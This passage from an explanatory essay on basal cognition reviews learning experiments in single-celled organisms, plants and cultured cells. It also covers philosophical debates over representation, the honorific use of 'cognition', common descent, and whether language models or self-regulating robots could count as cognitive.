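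He may well be right about why people dismissed Gelber, but her experiment could still have been flawed and her conclusion wrong. To settle the matter, researchers would need to repeat her work, tracking each cell's movements with modern cameras and measuring how many bacteria remain in the water.

### Later attempts at conditioning

Other experimenters have tried to condition ciliates with a tone and an electric shock. Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* describes a study in which the cells learned to respond to the tone alone and kept the response for at least 24 hours. They lost it when the tone came repeatedly without a shock, and regained it when the two were paired again. They apparently also distinguished a tone of 300 hertz from one of 500. We would expect these results from real conditioning, but other experiments on ciliates using shock or heat found no association.

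Only one published study, by Shirakawa and colleagues, has claimed associative learning in *Physarum*. They paired food with low temperature, and trained slime moulds later moved towards the cold, which untrained ones avoided. Cold affects a slime mould's metabolism, speed and senses, and the trained ones may have habituated to it. Reid reports that Shirakawa and colleagues conceded there were simpler explanations. Smith-Ferguson and colleagues suspect that other researchers have looked for associative learning in many kinds of organism without finding it. Reid thinks they are probably right, because negative results often go unpublished, but nobody has thoroughly tested whether *Physarum* can make associations.

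The evidence for learning is better in *Amoeba proteus*. In 2019 Ildefonso De la Fuente and colleagues exposed amoebae to an electric field and a chemical attractant together. Amoebae normally crawl towards the negative pole of an electric field, so the team put the attractant at the positive pole. When the field was later applied without the attractant, many of the amoebae crawled towards the positive pole, and they kept this up for 44 minutes on average. The group has since reported similar results in related species. Most of the evidence comes from this group, and an independent replication would strengthen the claim more than results from another species.

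In 2026 Gershman and colleagues reported an experiment on associative learning in *Stentor coeruleus*. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, the researchers gave cells a weak tap, which on its own made few of them contract, followed one second later by a strong tap. They repeated the pair every 45 seconds. After about ten pairs, the cells were contracting at the weak tap, but this response faded with further pairs.

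We would expect the rise if the cells had learned that a weak tap signals a strong one, and the later fall could be ordinary habituation. But ten strong taps might also make a cell contract more readily at any tap, which would be sensitisation. To distinguish the two explanations, other cells could be given the same weak and strong taps at unrelated times. The response to the weak tap should rise much less in this unpaired group if the cells have learned a link, and about as much if they are only sensitised. The result matters a great deal if it passes this test, because *Stentor coeruleus* is easy to tap by machine in large numbers and other laboratories could readily check it.

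Failure to condition a cell is weak evidence on its own that the cell cannot learn. Flatworms have brains, and psychologists claimed in the 1950s to have conditioned them with light and shock. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, from September 2026, reports that neither the old methods nor new ones worked on the two species. In one test, faint ultraviolet light signalled a shock, and 18 worms responded no more often as training went on. A laboratory could likewise fail to condition a ciliate that is able to learn.

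### Mimosa and the falling pot

Plants have been part of this debate since at least 1880, when Charles Darwin and his son Francis wrote that the tip of a root acts "like the brain of one of the lower animals". They had found that pressure on the tip sends an influence up the root that makes the part above bend away. Pecere (2026) points out in *Plant cognition after Darwin* that they also stressed plants' lack of nerves. He finds the same disagreement today as in the nineteenth century, between those who fear projecting human traits onto plants and those who see no reason why mental states should need nerves.

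*Mimosa pudica* folds its leaves when disturbed, which makes it the obvious plant to test for habituation. In 2014 Monica Gagliano and colleagues repeatedly dropped potted mimosas a short distance onto foam. The plants soon stopped folding their leaves when dropped, but still folded them when shaken. Some still kept their leaves open when dropped again almost a month later.

In 2018 Robert Biegler objected that the plants' response to shaking doesn't rule out fatigue, since a tired plant might still respond if shaking disturbs it more than the drop does. A fair test would use a new stimulus no stronger than the old one. The month-long effect is harder to explain by fatigue, but it could reflect some other lasting change in the leaves.

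### The dispute over peas

Gagliano and colleagues made the bolder claim in 2016 that garden peas can learn an association. They grew seedlings in Y-shaped mazes with a fan and a light at the top. For three days the fan came on before the light, on the same arm of the Y for some seedlings and on the opposite arm for others. The researchers then ran the fan without the light as the seedlings reached the fork. Most grew into the arm where the fan's position had previously predicted light.

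Using two training groups strengthens this experiment. If peas simply grew towards or away from moving air, both groups would have grown in the same direction relative to the fan. Instead they tended to go in opposite directions. The weakness is that each seedling makes only one choice, so small samples can easily mislead. For example, chance alone would lead at least 13 of 20 seedlings to choose the predicted arm about 13% of the time, but would lead at least 130 of 200 to do so less than once in 10,000 attempts.

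Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with a larger sample, and whoever analysed the plants' growth did not know how each plant had been trained. His results, published in 2020, showed no sign of learning. Gagliano and colleagues replied that his protocol was unsuitable for testing associative learning, and Markel defended it.

Pavlov could use food to train dogs because food reliably made them salivate. Similarly, a replication with peas is a fair test only if untrained seedlings in the new mazes reliably grow towards the light. If they do, and trained seedlings still ignore the fan, the original result was probably a fluke or an artefact. The best next step would be a joint experiment in which both sides agree beforehand on the lamps, the sample size and the analysis. Until an independent experiment clearly succeeds, we should not treat learning by association in plants as established.

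### Whether a mimosa can count

Mimosa leaves open and close on a daily rhythm. Vishton and Bartosh (2025), in *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, asked whether the plant's movements depend on how many times the light has come on. They gave mimosas two days with light for half the day, then a third day with none, and repeated this three-day cycle for weeks. Over about 15 days, the plants began to move more in the dark hours before the lights were due, and less before the day without light.

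A plant could do this by following a 72-hour clock, without counting, so Vishton and Bartosh changed the length of the day. When they shortened it from 24 hours to 20, the plants followed the new pattern at once. They then changed the day length after each three-day cycle, choosing it at random between 10 and 32 hours. The plants' movements became more erratic, but the main pattern persisted when days were 12 to 24 hours long.

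This also counts against the idea that the plants add up their hours of light. One 24-hour day has 12 hours of light, the same as two 12-hour days combined, so a plant that kept a running total would confuse the end of the first long day with the end of the second short one.

This is still far from counting. A plant uses up more of its stored sugar by the end of the dark day than by the end of either of the others, and it might be responding to changes in those reserves. Vishton and Bartosh discuss a similar case: wild tobacco seems to respond to the number of insects attacking it but actually responds to the amount of leaf damage. They call for a replication with additional controls.

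The larger case for plant cognition doesn't depend on these experiments. Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, describes plant behaviour as regulation spread throughout the organism. She accepts that plants have a minimal kind of cognition when they combine several signals, select among possible responses and use information that outlasts the stimulus. A plant could meet these conditions and still be unable to learn to associate a fan with light.

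### Human cells that respond to spacing

Students remember more if they spread their studying over several sessions than if they cram it into one. In 2024, Nikolay Kukushkin and colleagues found a similar effect in human cells that are not neurons. They used one cell line from kidney tissue and another from a tumour of nerve tissue, and added a gene that makes the cells glow when a protein called CREB is active. CREB switches genes on and is important in forming long-term memories in animals.

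Instead of lessons, the cells got chemical pulses that set off some of the same internal signals as learning does in neurons. Four spaced pulses made them glow more strongly and for longer than a single "massed" pulse. When the researchers blocked CREB, or an enzyme called ERK that also contributes to memory in animals, the advantage of spacing disappeared.

The kidney cell experiment is good evidence that the spacing effect doesn't require a network of neurons, and that signalling inside a single cell can produce something like it. It is weaker evidence that kidney cells learn. The experimenters measured a glow that they had engineered. Lyon's definition requires an organism to use what it retains to deal with its surroundings, and the cells did not do this. *Engineering Basal Cognition* goes further, presenting minimal genetic circuits for habituation, sensitisation and the spacing effect.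 If a few interacting genes are enough, the spacing effect is easier to produce, and so a weaker sign of memory, than it seems when we find it in students.

### How strong the evidence is

In the table, "absent" means that there is no good evidence for a capacity, which is different from evidence that the organism lacks it.

| Organism | Capacity | Evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Physarum* | Habituation | Strong | Large samples, both controls and a repeat, though absorbed chemicals may explain it |
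| *Physarum* | Sensitisation | Contested | Salt has produced opposite results |
| *Physarum* | Associative learning | Absent | The one published claim has simpler explanations |
| *Stentor coeruleus* | Habituation | Strong | Several experiments, with faster habituation the second time |
| *Stentor coeruleus* | Associative learning | Contested | A new result that other laboratories have yet to repeat |
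| *Stentor roeselii* | Ordered series of escape responses | Strong | Confirmed in 2019 with the right species |
| *Stentor roeselii* | Learning from the series | Absent | Dexter and his co-authors distinguish it from habituation and conditioning |
| *Paramecium* | Associative learning | Contested | Food left in the water may explain Gelber's results |
| *Amoeba proteus* | Associative learning | Contested | Mostly the work of one group |
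| *Mimosa pudica* | Habituation | Contested | Critics think fatigue is still possible |
| *Mimosa pudica* | Counting periods of light | Contested | A single study that needs more controls |
| Garden pea | Associative learning | Contested | A larger, blinded replication failed |
| Cultured human cells | Spacing effect | Strong | Found in two cell lines, but only as a chemical response |
| Cultured human cells | Associative learning | Absent | The spacing experiment did not test for it |

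Ignacio Loy and colleagues, who reviewed associative learning in invertebrates, plants and single-celled organisms in 2021, think that even a successful experiment may show only a superficial resemblance to animal learning. An organism can pass a behavioural test designed for rats through a different mechanism. A slime mould that has absorbed salt and a person who has stopped noticing nearby trains both respond less to a familiar stimulus and recover their response after a break. If that is all they have in common, "habituation" describes a pattern in behaviour but does little to explain its cause.

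A biogenic researcher can accept this for *Physarum* and still find the pattern worth studying, much as physiologists compare hearts that evolved separately. It is harder to tell whether the likeness ever extends to the underlying mechanism. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) emphasises that *Stentor coeruleus* habituates with molecular machinery like that of human neurons. But *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026) also reports that drugs that stop a cell from making new proteins speed up habituation in *Stentor*, contrary to their effect in animals. So the cell may use some of the same parts in a different arrangement.

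The question was on the programme of a workshop in Edinburgh in November 2026, where Loy and Marshall were due to speak. According to the announcement on McGivernLab's *Events* page, it "remains unresolved" whether methods developed for animals can be applied directly to microorganisms.

More demanding behavioural tests would help. If a rat has already learned that a tone predicts a shock, it learns much less about a light that later comes on with the tone before the shock. Psychologists take this to mean that the rat learns mainly from events it did not expect. In 2013 Prados and colleagues reported this kind of competition between signals in flatworms. Finding it in *Stentor* too would make absorbed chemicals and general excitability much less plausible explanations of its behaviour.

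## Objections about meaning, explanatory gain and common descent

Three objections would remain even if other laboratories repeated the conditioning experiment on *Stentor coeruleus* and every control supported the result. A critic could accept that the cell links one tap with another but deny that it has cognition, on the grounds that nothing inside it means anything. Another might ask what we gain by using the word "cognition". A third might doubt that learning in *Stentor* has any historical connection with learning in people.

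### Adams's argument from content

Fred Adams's argument against cognition in bacteria and plants has three premises:

1. A process is cognitive only if it uses representations with conceptual content.
2. Such representations can be false, and they distinguish between different ways of thinking about the same thing.
3. Bacteria and plants control their behaviour by detecting conditions and responding to feedback, which requires no such representations.

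He concludes that bacteria and plants do not have cognition.

The requirement that a representation can be false separates content from mere information. A tree's rings carry information about its age, because trees in seasonal climates usually add one ring a year. If a 100-year-old tree has 101 rings because it added two in one year, someone who counts them and believes the tree is 101 has a false belief, but the rings themselves are not mistaken.

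Philosophers call the other requirement intensionality, spelled with an "s" to distinguish it from intentionality. Adams's example is the temperature of a room, which is physically the average energy of motion of the molecules in its air. Someone whose skin registers a rise in temperature is therefore also registering faster molecules. But a person who has never heard of molecules can still think that the room is getting warmer. That thought represents the change as warming and not as molecules speeding up. A thermostat can't make this distinction, because it responds to the temperature and the motion of the molecules as the same thing.

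*E. coli* seems to be like the thermostat in this respect. The cell responds to aspartate, but as far as anyone knows, it has no further state in which it takes the aspartate to be food and not just a molecule of a certain shape.

Adams compares a plant that folds its leaves in the cold to an automatic garage door that stops when its sensor detects something in the way. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo quote this comparison in *Are plants cognitive?*, along with his view that talk of plants learning or deciding is harmless as a metaphor. Adams objects when people mean it literally. In a letter published in Inference's *Shining a Light on Cognition*, he complains of "very smart people" who credit plants and bacteria with the same kind of cognition as humans and animals.

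Adams and Kenneth Aizawa also require that a cognitive state not get its content from other states that already have content. A fuel gauge fails this condition because its needle means "empty" only to the people who made it and read it. Bacteria have less trouble meeting the condition, since nobody designed their receptors or needs to read them.

Lee points out that the premise that cognition needs representations belongs to a widely used scientific framework and keeps cognition separate from behaviour, so it is not just a prejudice in favour of people. If we say a plant has cognition because it forages flexibly, we can't then explain its flexible foraging by its cognition. Anyone who defines cognition as a kind of behaviour has this problem. Lyon avoids it by defining cognition as the mechanisms behind the behaviour, but she then has to say which mechanisms count.

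### Whether Adams assumes what he has to show

Segundo-Ortin and Calvo accuse Adams of assuming the conclusion he is supposed to prove. Their main example is the mallow *Lavatera cretica*, whose leaves turn overnight towards the coming sunrise. Adams agrees that anticipation is "the right kind of capacity" for cognition, but he denies that the mallow has it in the relevant sense, because whatever turns the leaves probably doesn't represent the future. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo answer that he has confused what the plant does with how to explain it. Some theories explain human cognition without representations too, so he can't simply assume that anticipation requires them. They add that his standard may exclude most animals, because it is unclear how many species have concepts.

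Segundo-Ortin and Calvo also try to show that plants are more flexible than a garage door. They describe an experiment in which Li and Zhang grew seedlings of *Arabidopsis*, a small weed, in a bottle with ordinary nutrient jelly above a layer of salty jelly. The roots grew downwards at first, then curved back up before reaching the salty layer. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo admit that a simple rule, in which enough salt overrides the pull of gravity, might explain this.

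Even a much more complicated rule would not answer Adams's main argument. An aircraft's autopilot combines many measurements and adjusts to changing conditions, but we can explain how it does this without crediting it with concepts. Evidence of flexibility counts against the claim that plants have only hardwired reflexes, but it does not show that anything in a plant has content.

Sims's reply is better because it uses only human examples. Adams supports his criterion by appealing to what cognitive scientists study. But they also study how a baseball fielder catches a high ball, and the fielder can do this without thinking about where the ball will land, by running so that it keeps a steady position in view. Adams could say that this isn't really cognition, but he would then be using his criterion to decide which research counts as cognitive science, and could no longer use that research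 to support the criterion.

### A simpler kind of content

Sims accepts that cognition requires states that are about something, but thinks these states can be much simpler than beliefs. On his account, activity inside an organism is about a future condition if it prepares the organism for that condition in a way that serves its long-term survival. Some wild strains of yeast, for example, prefer glucose but can also live on galactose. When glucose starts to run low, they begin making what they need to digest galactose, sometimes almost four hours before the glucose is gone. If the glucose doesn't run out, the yeast has wasted the energy it used to prepare, which Sims counts as a kind of error.

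The yeast therefore meets one of Adams's requirements, if we accept Sims's idea of error. It doesn't meet the other, because we have no reason to think it can pick out the coming shortage in one way and not another. Sims places that ability at the far end of a continuum, along with human plans for events years away.

Adams could reply that the yeast has made no mistake. It detected a real fall in glucose, and a chemical process followed. We call the result a mistake because we know what would have been better for the yeast. Sims needs survival to be a standard for the yeast itself, not just one we apply to it. The argument from self-production is meant to show this, but someone who rejects it will see the yeast's response as only wasteful chemistry.

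The replies to Adams can beg the question too. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo propose treating cognition as intelligent behaviour, meaning flexible and adaptive interaction with the environment. This assumes that representations aren't necessary, which Adams denies. Lee expects a stalemate for this reason, and Facchin's account of rival traditions in cognitive science also suggests one. Sims assumes less, because he agrees with Adams that content is necessary and disputes only how rich it has to be. But the example of the fielder doesn't settle that dispute, because fielders also have concepts, even if they don't use them to catch the ball.

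Neither Adams nor his critics have settled whether cognition requires concepts. His argument is still useful because it distinguishes abilities that people tend to group under the word "information". A yeast cell can plausibly be in a state that is wrong by the standard of its own needs, but there is no good evidence that any organism without neurons can think of one thing in two different ways.

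### The Mere Honorific Conclusion

An honorific is a title that expresses respect, such as "Sir". Colaço (2023), in *Connecting Unconventional Cognition to Humans*, considers the possibility that "cognitive" has become one. The Mere Honorific Conclusion is that calling a system cognitive says only that it is worth investigating. The reasoning that leads to it goes roughly like this:

1. Sceptics and supporters agree that bacteria, slime moulds and plants do things worth studying.
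2. Supporters admit that these things differ from human cognition, both in how researchers test for them and in the mechanisms behind them.
3. Supporters often rely on new definitions of cognition, which the sceptics reject.
4. If calling these things cognitive lets us infer nothing more about them, the word adds only praise.

Colaço doubts that any supporter would accept this conclusion, and uses it to work out what supporters must do to avoid it. A new definition does not settle the dispute by itself. If a botanist proves that mimosas meet Lyon's definition of cognition, a supporter will conclude that mimosas have cognition, while a sceptic will conclude that the definition is too broad.

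A useful scientific term lets us infer more than we had to know to apply it. A doctor who identifies measles from a rash and a fever can infer its cause, its likely course and how it spreads. If we learn that a slime mould has "memory" but can infer nothing from this about how it stores information or when it will forget, the term is of very little use.

Some sceptics think the wider use of "cognition" does harm. Florka (2025), in *Do Plants Have Cognition?*, argues that it misleads people looking for the biological basis of cognition, who may concentrate on features such as chemical signalling that are common to living things but are not enough for cognition.

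Michael Levin takes the opposite view. In a 2021 talk, as paraphrased by Colaço, Levin said that sceptics often tell him his research is valuable but ask why he doesn't call what he has found "schmognition". He replies that using separate words would make it harder to explain human and non-human cases together.

Levin is right that words affect what researchers compare. Someone who studies memory in rats is more likely to read an article about memory in bacteria than one about "receptor methylation". But scientists don't need a shared name to unify two subjects, as physicists showed with electricity and magnetism, and a shared name isn't enough if the subjects have little in common. His reply is a good reason to look for a common explanation, but it isn't evidence that there is one.

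Colaço points out that a shared mathematical model is not enough either, because one model can describe very different things. The same equation describes a weight bouncing on a spring and the current in a simple electrical circuit. We can learn something real about both from the equation, but it doesn't make them the same kind of thing.

### Colaço's two ways out

Colaço thinks supporters can block the conclusion through unification or new research, which he calls generativity. Either way, we have to learn something about human beings from their work, because both sides agree that humans have cognition.

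To unify the subject, supporters would have to revise concepts such as memory so that they explain the human case better and also cover slime moulds. Neuroscientists usually explain memory by changes in synapses, the connections between neurons. Some researchers argue that molecules inside cells also store part of what we remember, though this is controversial. Single-celled organisms are useful for investigating this idea because they have no synapses. If the molecules that store habituation in *Stentor* also stored some human memories, we would have a substantial reason to use the same word for both. Kukushkin's finding of a spacing effect in human kidney cells was a small step in this direction.

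The other response to the objection is to treat a broad definition as a hypothesis. Lyon's broad sense of memory, which covers any retention of information, is far too thin as an account of human memory, but it gives researchers a set of cases to examine for further similarities. For instance, *Stentor coeruleus* and animals both habituate faster the second time, while a dented car door, which has memory in the same broad sense, shows no such effect. If researchers kept finding such similarities among organisms, they would have reason to think that the definition, perhaps with some changes, describes a real category, but they should abandon it if they found none.

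Colaço writes that the programme "will degenerate and ought to be reoriented or abandoned" if its supporters can't establish the connections with human cognition.

A biogenic researcher might object that Colaço's test is too strict and brings back the human standard. Suppose biologists found a mechanism of memory shared by bacteria, fungi and plants but absent from animals. It would be a major discovery, but under Colaço's test it would not help show that these organisms have cognition.

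The complaint holds only if the test is meant to measure the value of the research. Colaço (2022), in *Why studying plant cognition is valuable, even if plants aren't cognitive*, had already separated that value from the question of whether plants have cognition. Biologists could value the shared mechanism and give it its own name. They would need to connect it to the human case only if they wanted to call it cognition.

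### Comparing plants with animals one feature at a time

Lee would put off the question of whether plants have cognition and first ask which features of cognition they have. These include capacities, such as learning, and the mechanisms that usually produce them. Lee compares this to research on viruses. If we decided whether viruses are alive, we would still not know how they resemble cells and how they differ.

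We can establish how a Venus flytrap works without agreeing on a definition of cognition. Its trap has sensitive hairs on the inside, and a single touch doesn't close it. The plant stores an electrical charge for up to about twenty seconds after the first touch, and a second touch within that time sets off an electrical impulse that closes the trap. So the flytrap keeps information briefly and uses a kind of electrical signal that animals also use, but it has no nervous system.

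Lee suggests that treating plants as cognitive may be most useful as a guide to research, because it prompts researchers to look for abilities they would otherwise ignore. The pea experiments show the benefit and the risk. Gagliano and colleagues might never have tested peas for associative learning if they had thought of plants as machines, but a larger replication found no sign of such learning.

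This approach concedes much to the sceptics. Someone who agrees with Adams could make all of Lee's comparisons and still deny that plants have cognition. Lee accepts this, so the benefit comes from the comparisons rather than from calling plants cognitive.

### The Explanatory Parity Heuristic

The conference abstract *Beyond the Mark of the Cognitive* (2026) offers a rule for deciding when such a comparison supports more than a loose analogy. It finds it plausible that plants process information under each of three philosophical accounts of information, but none of these accounts is enough to show that plants have cognition. It therefore turns to how scientists explain particular behaviours.

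Its Explanatory Parity Heuristic applies when the best explanation of an undisputed case of cognition relies on a certain organisation of information. If a similar organisation plays the same role in the best explanation of a plant's behaviour, we have some reason to extend the cognitive explanation to the plant. This support is provisional and covers only the capacity in question. It disappears if a simpler explanation that doesn't rely on that organisation accounts for the plant's behaviour equally well.

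The abstract's example is an experiment on pea roots by Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh, which Segundo-Ortin and Calvo describe. The experimenters divided each plant's roots between two pots, one with a constant nutrient concentration and one with a varying concentration. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when it supplied enough for their needs, but more in the variable pot when the constant one supplied too little for them to survive.

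Biologists explain some animals' choices in a similar way. A small bird that can't survive the night on a steady but poor supply of food has a better chance with a variable one. Suppose a pea plant needs 5 units of nutrients a day and both pots supply the same amount on average. The last column of the table, which also uses invented numbers, shows a simpler explanation.

| Conditions | Constant pot | Variable pot | Chance of getting 5 units | Growth if each root responds only to its own pot |
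|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 6 units | 2 or 10 units | Constant 100%, variable 50% | Constant 7, variable 5.5 |
| Poor | 4 units | 0 or 8 units | Constant 0%, variable 50% | Constant 3, variable 4.5 |

In the simpler explanation, roots grow slowly when nutrients are scarce, speed up at middling concentrations, and level off when nutrients are plentiful. Suppose growth is 0, 1, 3, 7, 9 and 10 at concentrations of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. In the rich case, the constant pot stays at 6 and produces growth of 7, while the variable pot switches between 2 and 10 and averages (1 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5.5. In the poor case, the constant pot stays at 4 and produces 3, while the variable pot switches between 0 and 8 and averages (0 + 9) ÷ 2 = 4.5. The plant appears to switch from avoiding risk to seeking it, although no part of it has compared the risks or assessed what the whole plant needs.

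An experimenter could distinguish the explanations by feeding a starving plant through a third group of roots while leaving the two poor pots unchanged. If each root responds only to its own pot, the plant should still favour the variable one. If the plant takes its overall needs into account, it should switch to the constant one, which would make the comparison with the hungry bird much stronger.

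Even then, the heuristic would support only the claim that peas are sensitive to risk in roughly the way birds are. It would not persuade Adams, who could say that a bird's choice isn't cognitive either unless the bird uses concepts. But it does answer the charge that cognitive words are mere praise, because anyone who applies them to peas is committed to a prediction that could turn out false.

### Likeness without common descent

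The objection from descent concerns what we can learn about people from organisms without neurons:

1. Biogenic researchers study simple organisms partly because they believe that human cognition evolved from simpler forms.
2. A capacity in bacteria can show us an earlier form of a human capacity only if both come from a common ancestor.
3. Similar capacities can also evolve separately, so similarity alone doesn't show common ancestry.

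It follows that finding memory in bacteria and in people doesn't by itself tell us anything about how human memory began.

A similarity inherited from a common ancestor is a homology. Biologists call other similarities homoplasies, and many of these result from convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits independently. The wings of birds and bats are homologous as forelimbs, because both groups inherited the same arm bones from a four-limbed ancestor, but they are convergent as wings, because that ancestor couldn't fly. So whether two traits are homologous depends on the level at which we compare them.

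Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims think that basal cognition researchers have paid too little attention to this difference. If all living things inherited the cognitive toolkit, their last universal common ancestor must have had it, and showing this requires evidence from many branches of the tree of life. In the 2021 double issue that launched the programme, only one article had a section on convergent evolution, and it dealt only with animal nervous systems.

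Simple organisms alive today can also be misleading guides to the past. Choanoflagellates, the closest living relatives of animals, are single-celled and lack some genes that help animal cells stick together. Biologists found these genes in *Capsaspora*, another single-celled relative, so the common ancestor of all three groups probably had them and choanoflagellates lost them. Choanoflagellates alone might have suggested that the genes first appeared in animals. Today's bacteria have likewise had as long to evolve as we have, so we can't treat them as our ancestors just because they are simple.

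### Figdor's criticism of shared models

The philosopher Carrie Figdor applies a similar criticism to mathematical models. Researchers can often use the same kind of feedback model to describe the behaviour of a plant and of an animal that everyone regards as cognitive. According to Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims, Figdor objects that such models leave out how the two behaviours are related in evolutionary history and in the concepts we use to describe them.

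Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims reply that every model leaves things out. A feedback model can show that a particular mechanism could produce a particular behaviour, and biologists can investigate ancestry by other means, such as comparing genomes. This is a fair defence of the models, but by making it they concede Figdor's main point. If a feedback model fits both a root and a rat, the two may solve a problem in similar ways, but we still don't know whether they inherited the solution from a common ancestor.

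According to Colaço, Figdor has also argued that the similarities may give us reason to reconsider what psychological words mean when we apply them to humans.

### The lesson of the *Hox* genes

Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims draw their advice from evolutionary developmental biology, which studies how the development of organisms evolved. In 1963 the biologist Ernst Mayr wrote that the search for homologous genes was "quite futile" except in very close relatives. Two decades later, researchers found that genes they knew from fruit flies also exist in many other animals. These included the *Hox* genes, which help lay out the body from head to tail, and mutations in them can give a fly legs where its antennae should be.

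Mayr was a leading expert, and his expectation about distant relatives was wrong, so we should be wary of dismissing the search for mechanisms shared by bacteria and brains.

But the discovery also created a puzzle that biologists called the *Hox* paradox. If a coconut crab and a star-nosed mole build their bodies with the same basic set of genes, why do they look so different? Much of the answer is that evolution changed how the genes interact and gave some of them new functions. Finding the same gene in two animals therefore doesn't show that the structures it helps to build are the same. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims conclude that basal cognition researchers should study differences as carefully as similarities.

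The comparison is less favourable to basal cognition in one respect. The developmental toolkit consists of genes and other mechanisms, whereas Lyon's toolkit consists of capacities that mechanisms have to explain. Finding memory in both a bacterium and a mouse is therefore more like finding legs on both a fly and a mouse than like finding *Hox* genes in both. Biologists still have to discover which mechanisms produce memory in the bacterium and the mouse, and where those mechanisms came from.

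### Potassium signals in biofilms and brains

Bacterial biofilms provide a test case. When a neuron fires, its voltage jumps, and potassium flowing out through membrane channels helps bring it back down. Prindle and colleagues found that *Bacillus subtilis* also uses potassium channels to send electrical signals. Starved cells inside the biofilm release potassium, which changes the voltage of their neighbours. The neighbours then release potassium too, spreading the signal.

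Yang and colleagues linked these channels to a form of memory. They briefly shone light on some cells in a biofilm, and for hours afterwards the voltage of those cells responded differently from the voltage of unexposed cells. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims ask why memory based on potassium channels works so differently in biofilms and in animals if both use the same kind of mechanism.

As with wings, the answer about ancestry may depend on the level at which the traits are compared. Potassium channels in bacteria and animals are similar enough in structure that biologists generally regard them as related. That doesn't establish that the two kinds of signalling are homologous, and it is even weaker evidence that the two kinds of memory are. Early cells may have used the channels to control their internal chemistry, and the ancestors of *Bacillus* and of animals may have started using them for signalling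 independently. The table shows what evidence would help to decide.

| Level | Evidence for common descent | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The channels | The family tree of the channel genes matches that of the organisms | The genes moved between lineages later, as bacterial genes often do |
| Signalling between cells | Many lineages between bacteria and animals signal this way, using related parts to control the channels | Only scattered lineages do, and they control the channels with unrelated parts |
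| Memory | Related molecules store the effect of past events, and intermediate lineages have them too | Unrelated molecules store it, or the ability appears only in distant lineages |

To collect this evidence, biologists would have to look beyond *Bacillus* and neurons to other bacteria, archaea (single-celled organisms more closely related to us than bacteria are), choanoflagellates, *Capsaspora* and sponges. If eight lineages branched off one after another between the common ancestor and animals, and none of them used potassium to signal between cells, then inheriting the ability from that ancestor would require nine changes, one gain and eight losses. Separate origins in *Bacillus* and animals would require only two.

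The smaller number doesn't settle the matter, because a lineage can lose a complicated ability much more easily than it can evolve one. For this kind of reason, Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims warn against favouring gains over losses. Researchers would also have to look for traces of loss in the eight lineages, such as broken versions of the genes that control the signals.

If biofilm memory and human memory turned out to have evolved independently, both could still be memory. Leaves probably evolved more than once, and botanists call them all leaves. We could no longer use the biofilm to reconstruct how human memory began, or assume that a drug that affects one would affect the other. But two independent origins would support the idea that living things facing certain problems tend to evolve memory more strongly than a single origin would. Elliot Meyerowitz similarly argued that because plants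 and animals evolved multicellular bodies separately, what their development has in common can show what any such body requires.

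## Computers, robots and engineered living tissue

If evolution could produce memory twice, people might be able to build it, but the biogenic approach takes no position on this. Lyon and Keijzer write that whether a machine could "either mimic or instantiate these processes is beside the point", because they want to explain cognition in organisms. Similarly, a physiologist can study how hearts pump without deciding whether a mechanical pump is a heart.

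Lyon's definition is less neutral because it restricts cognition to organisms. Anyone who defends that restriction needs to explain why being an organism matters for cognition.

### The argument for exclusion

The usual reason has three premises:

1. A system has cognition only if it handles information in the service of its own existential needs.
2. Only a system that must act to go on existing has such needs.
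3. Today's language models, and the software agents built on them, do not have to act to go on existing.

It follows that they don't have cognition, however well they perform.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, give a detailed version of this argument, but about agency rather than cognition. They require an agent to produce or at least sustain itself, to have norms that arise from doing so, and to be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions, but they argue that ChatGPT, which they call a "library-that-talks", does not, because people build and maintain it, engineers choose the measure of error used to train it, and it responds only when someone types a prompt.

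They don't require metabolism. A person's habits can also sustain one another and give rise to norms, as when a philosopher struggles to write a good article because being a philosopher matters to her. A machine could therefore meet their conditions without being alive if its patterns of activity sustained themselves in a similar way.

### Serving someone else's needs

The premise that cognition must serve a system's own needs is open to doubt. A dialysis machine really filters blood, as a kidney does, even though it works for the patient's benefit. A language model might similarly do real cognitive work to serve its users' needs.

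A defender of the premise can reply that the machine filters but doesn't excrete, because excretion is an organism's removal of its own waste. The disagreement is then over whether cognition is more like filtering, which anything with the right mechanism can do, or more like excretion, which only an organism can do. On Lyon's definition, it is more like excretion. But mathematics done for its own sake is a reason to think it is more like filtering, since we count it as cognition although it does nothing to keep the mathematician alive.

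### Robots that regulate themselves

The premise about needs is easier to test, because engineers have built machines that regulate their own internal state. Ashby built one, the homeostat, in the early days of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cognition spaces* how it randomly rearranged its connections whenever it left a viable range, until it became stable again.

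A more recent method is homeostatic reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns to choose actions that bring it more reward, and the reward comes from outside. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews a version in which reward is a reduction in the distance between an internal variable and its ideal value. In the simplest case, the reward for an action is the distance before the action minus the distance after it.

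Suppose a robot's ideal battery level is 80%. Charging from 30% to 50% reduces the distance from that ideal from 50 to 30, so the reward is 20. Charging from 80% to 100% increases the distance from 0 to 20, so the reward is −20. Whether the same amount of charge is good or bad for the robot depends on its current battery level, much as Lyon's valence depends on an organism's present state.

But a variable in a program can have an ideal value without mattering to the robot. The robot Reachy in *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024) has variables for thirst, hunger and curiosity. It babbles to express whichever need is most urgent, and a person learns to offer it a drink, a cookie or a teddy bear. Reachy doesn't need to drink, so its thirst counts as a need only because the designers labelled it one.

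*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes variables that track a machine's real condition, such as its energy supply, the strain on its moving parts and its temperature. A robot that ignores overheating may burn out. But its designers choose how much weight it gives these variables relative to its task, and if they set that weight to zero, the robot would work until it broke. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) goes further by giving an agent a "vulnerable" body, in which a poor internal state makes it harder for the agent to improve that state, as when a starving animal becomes too weak to hunt.

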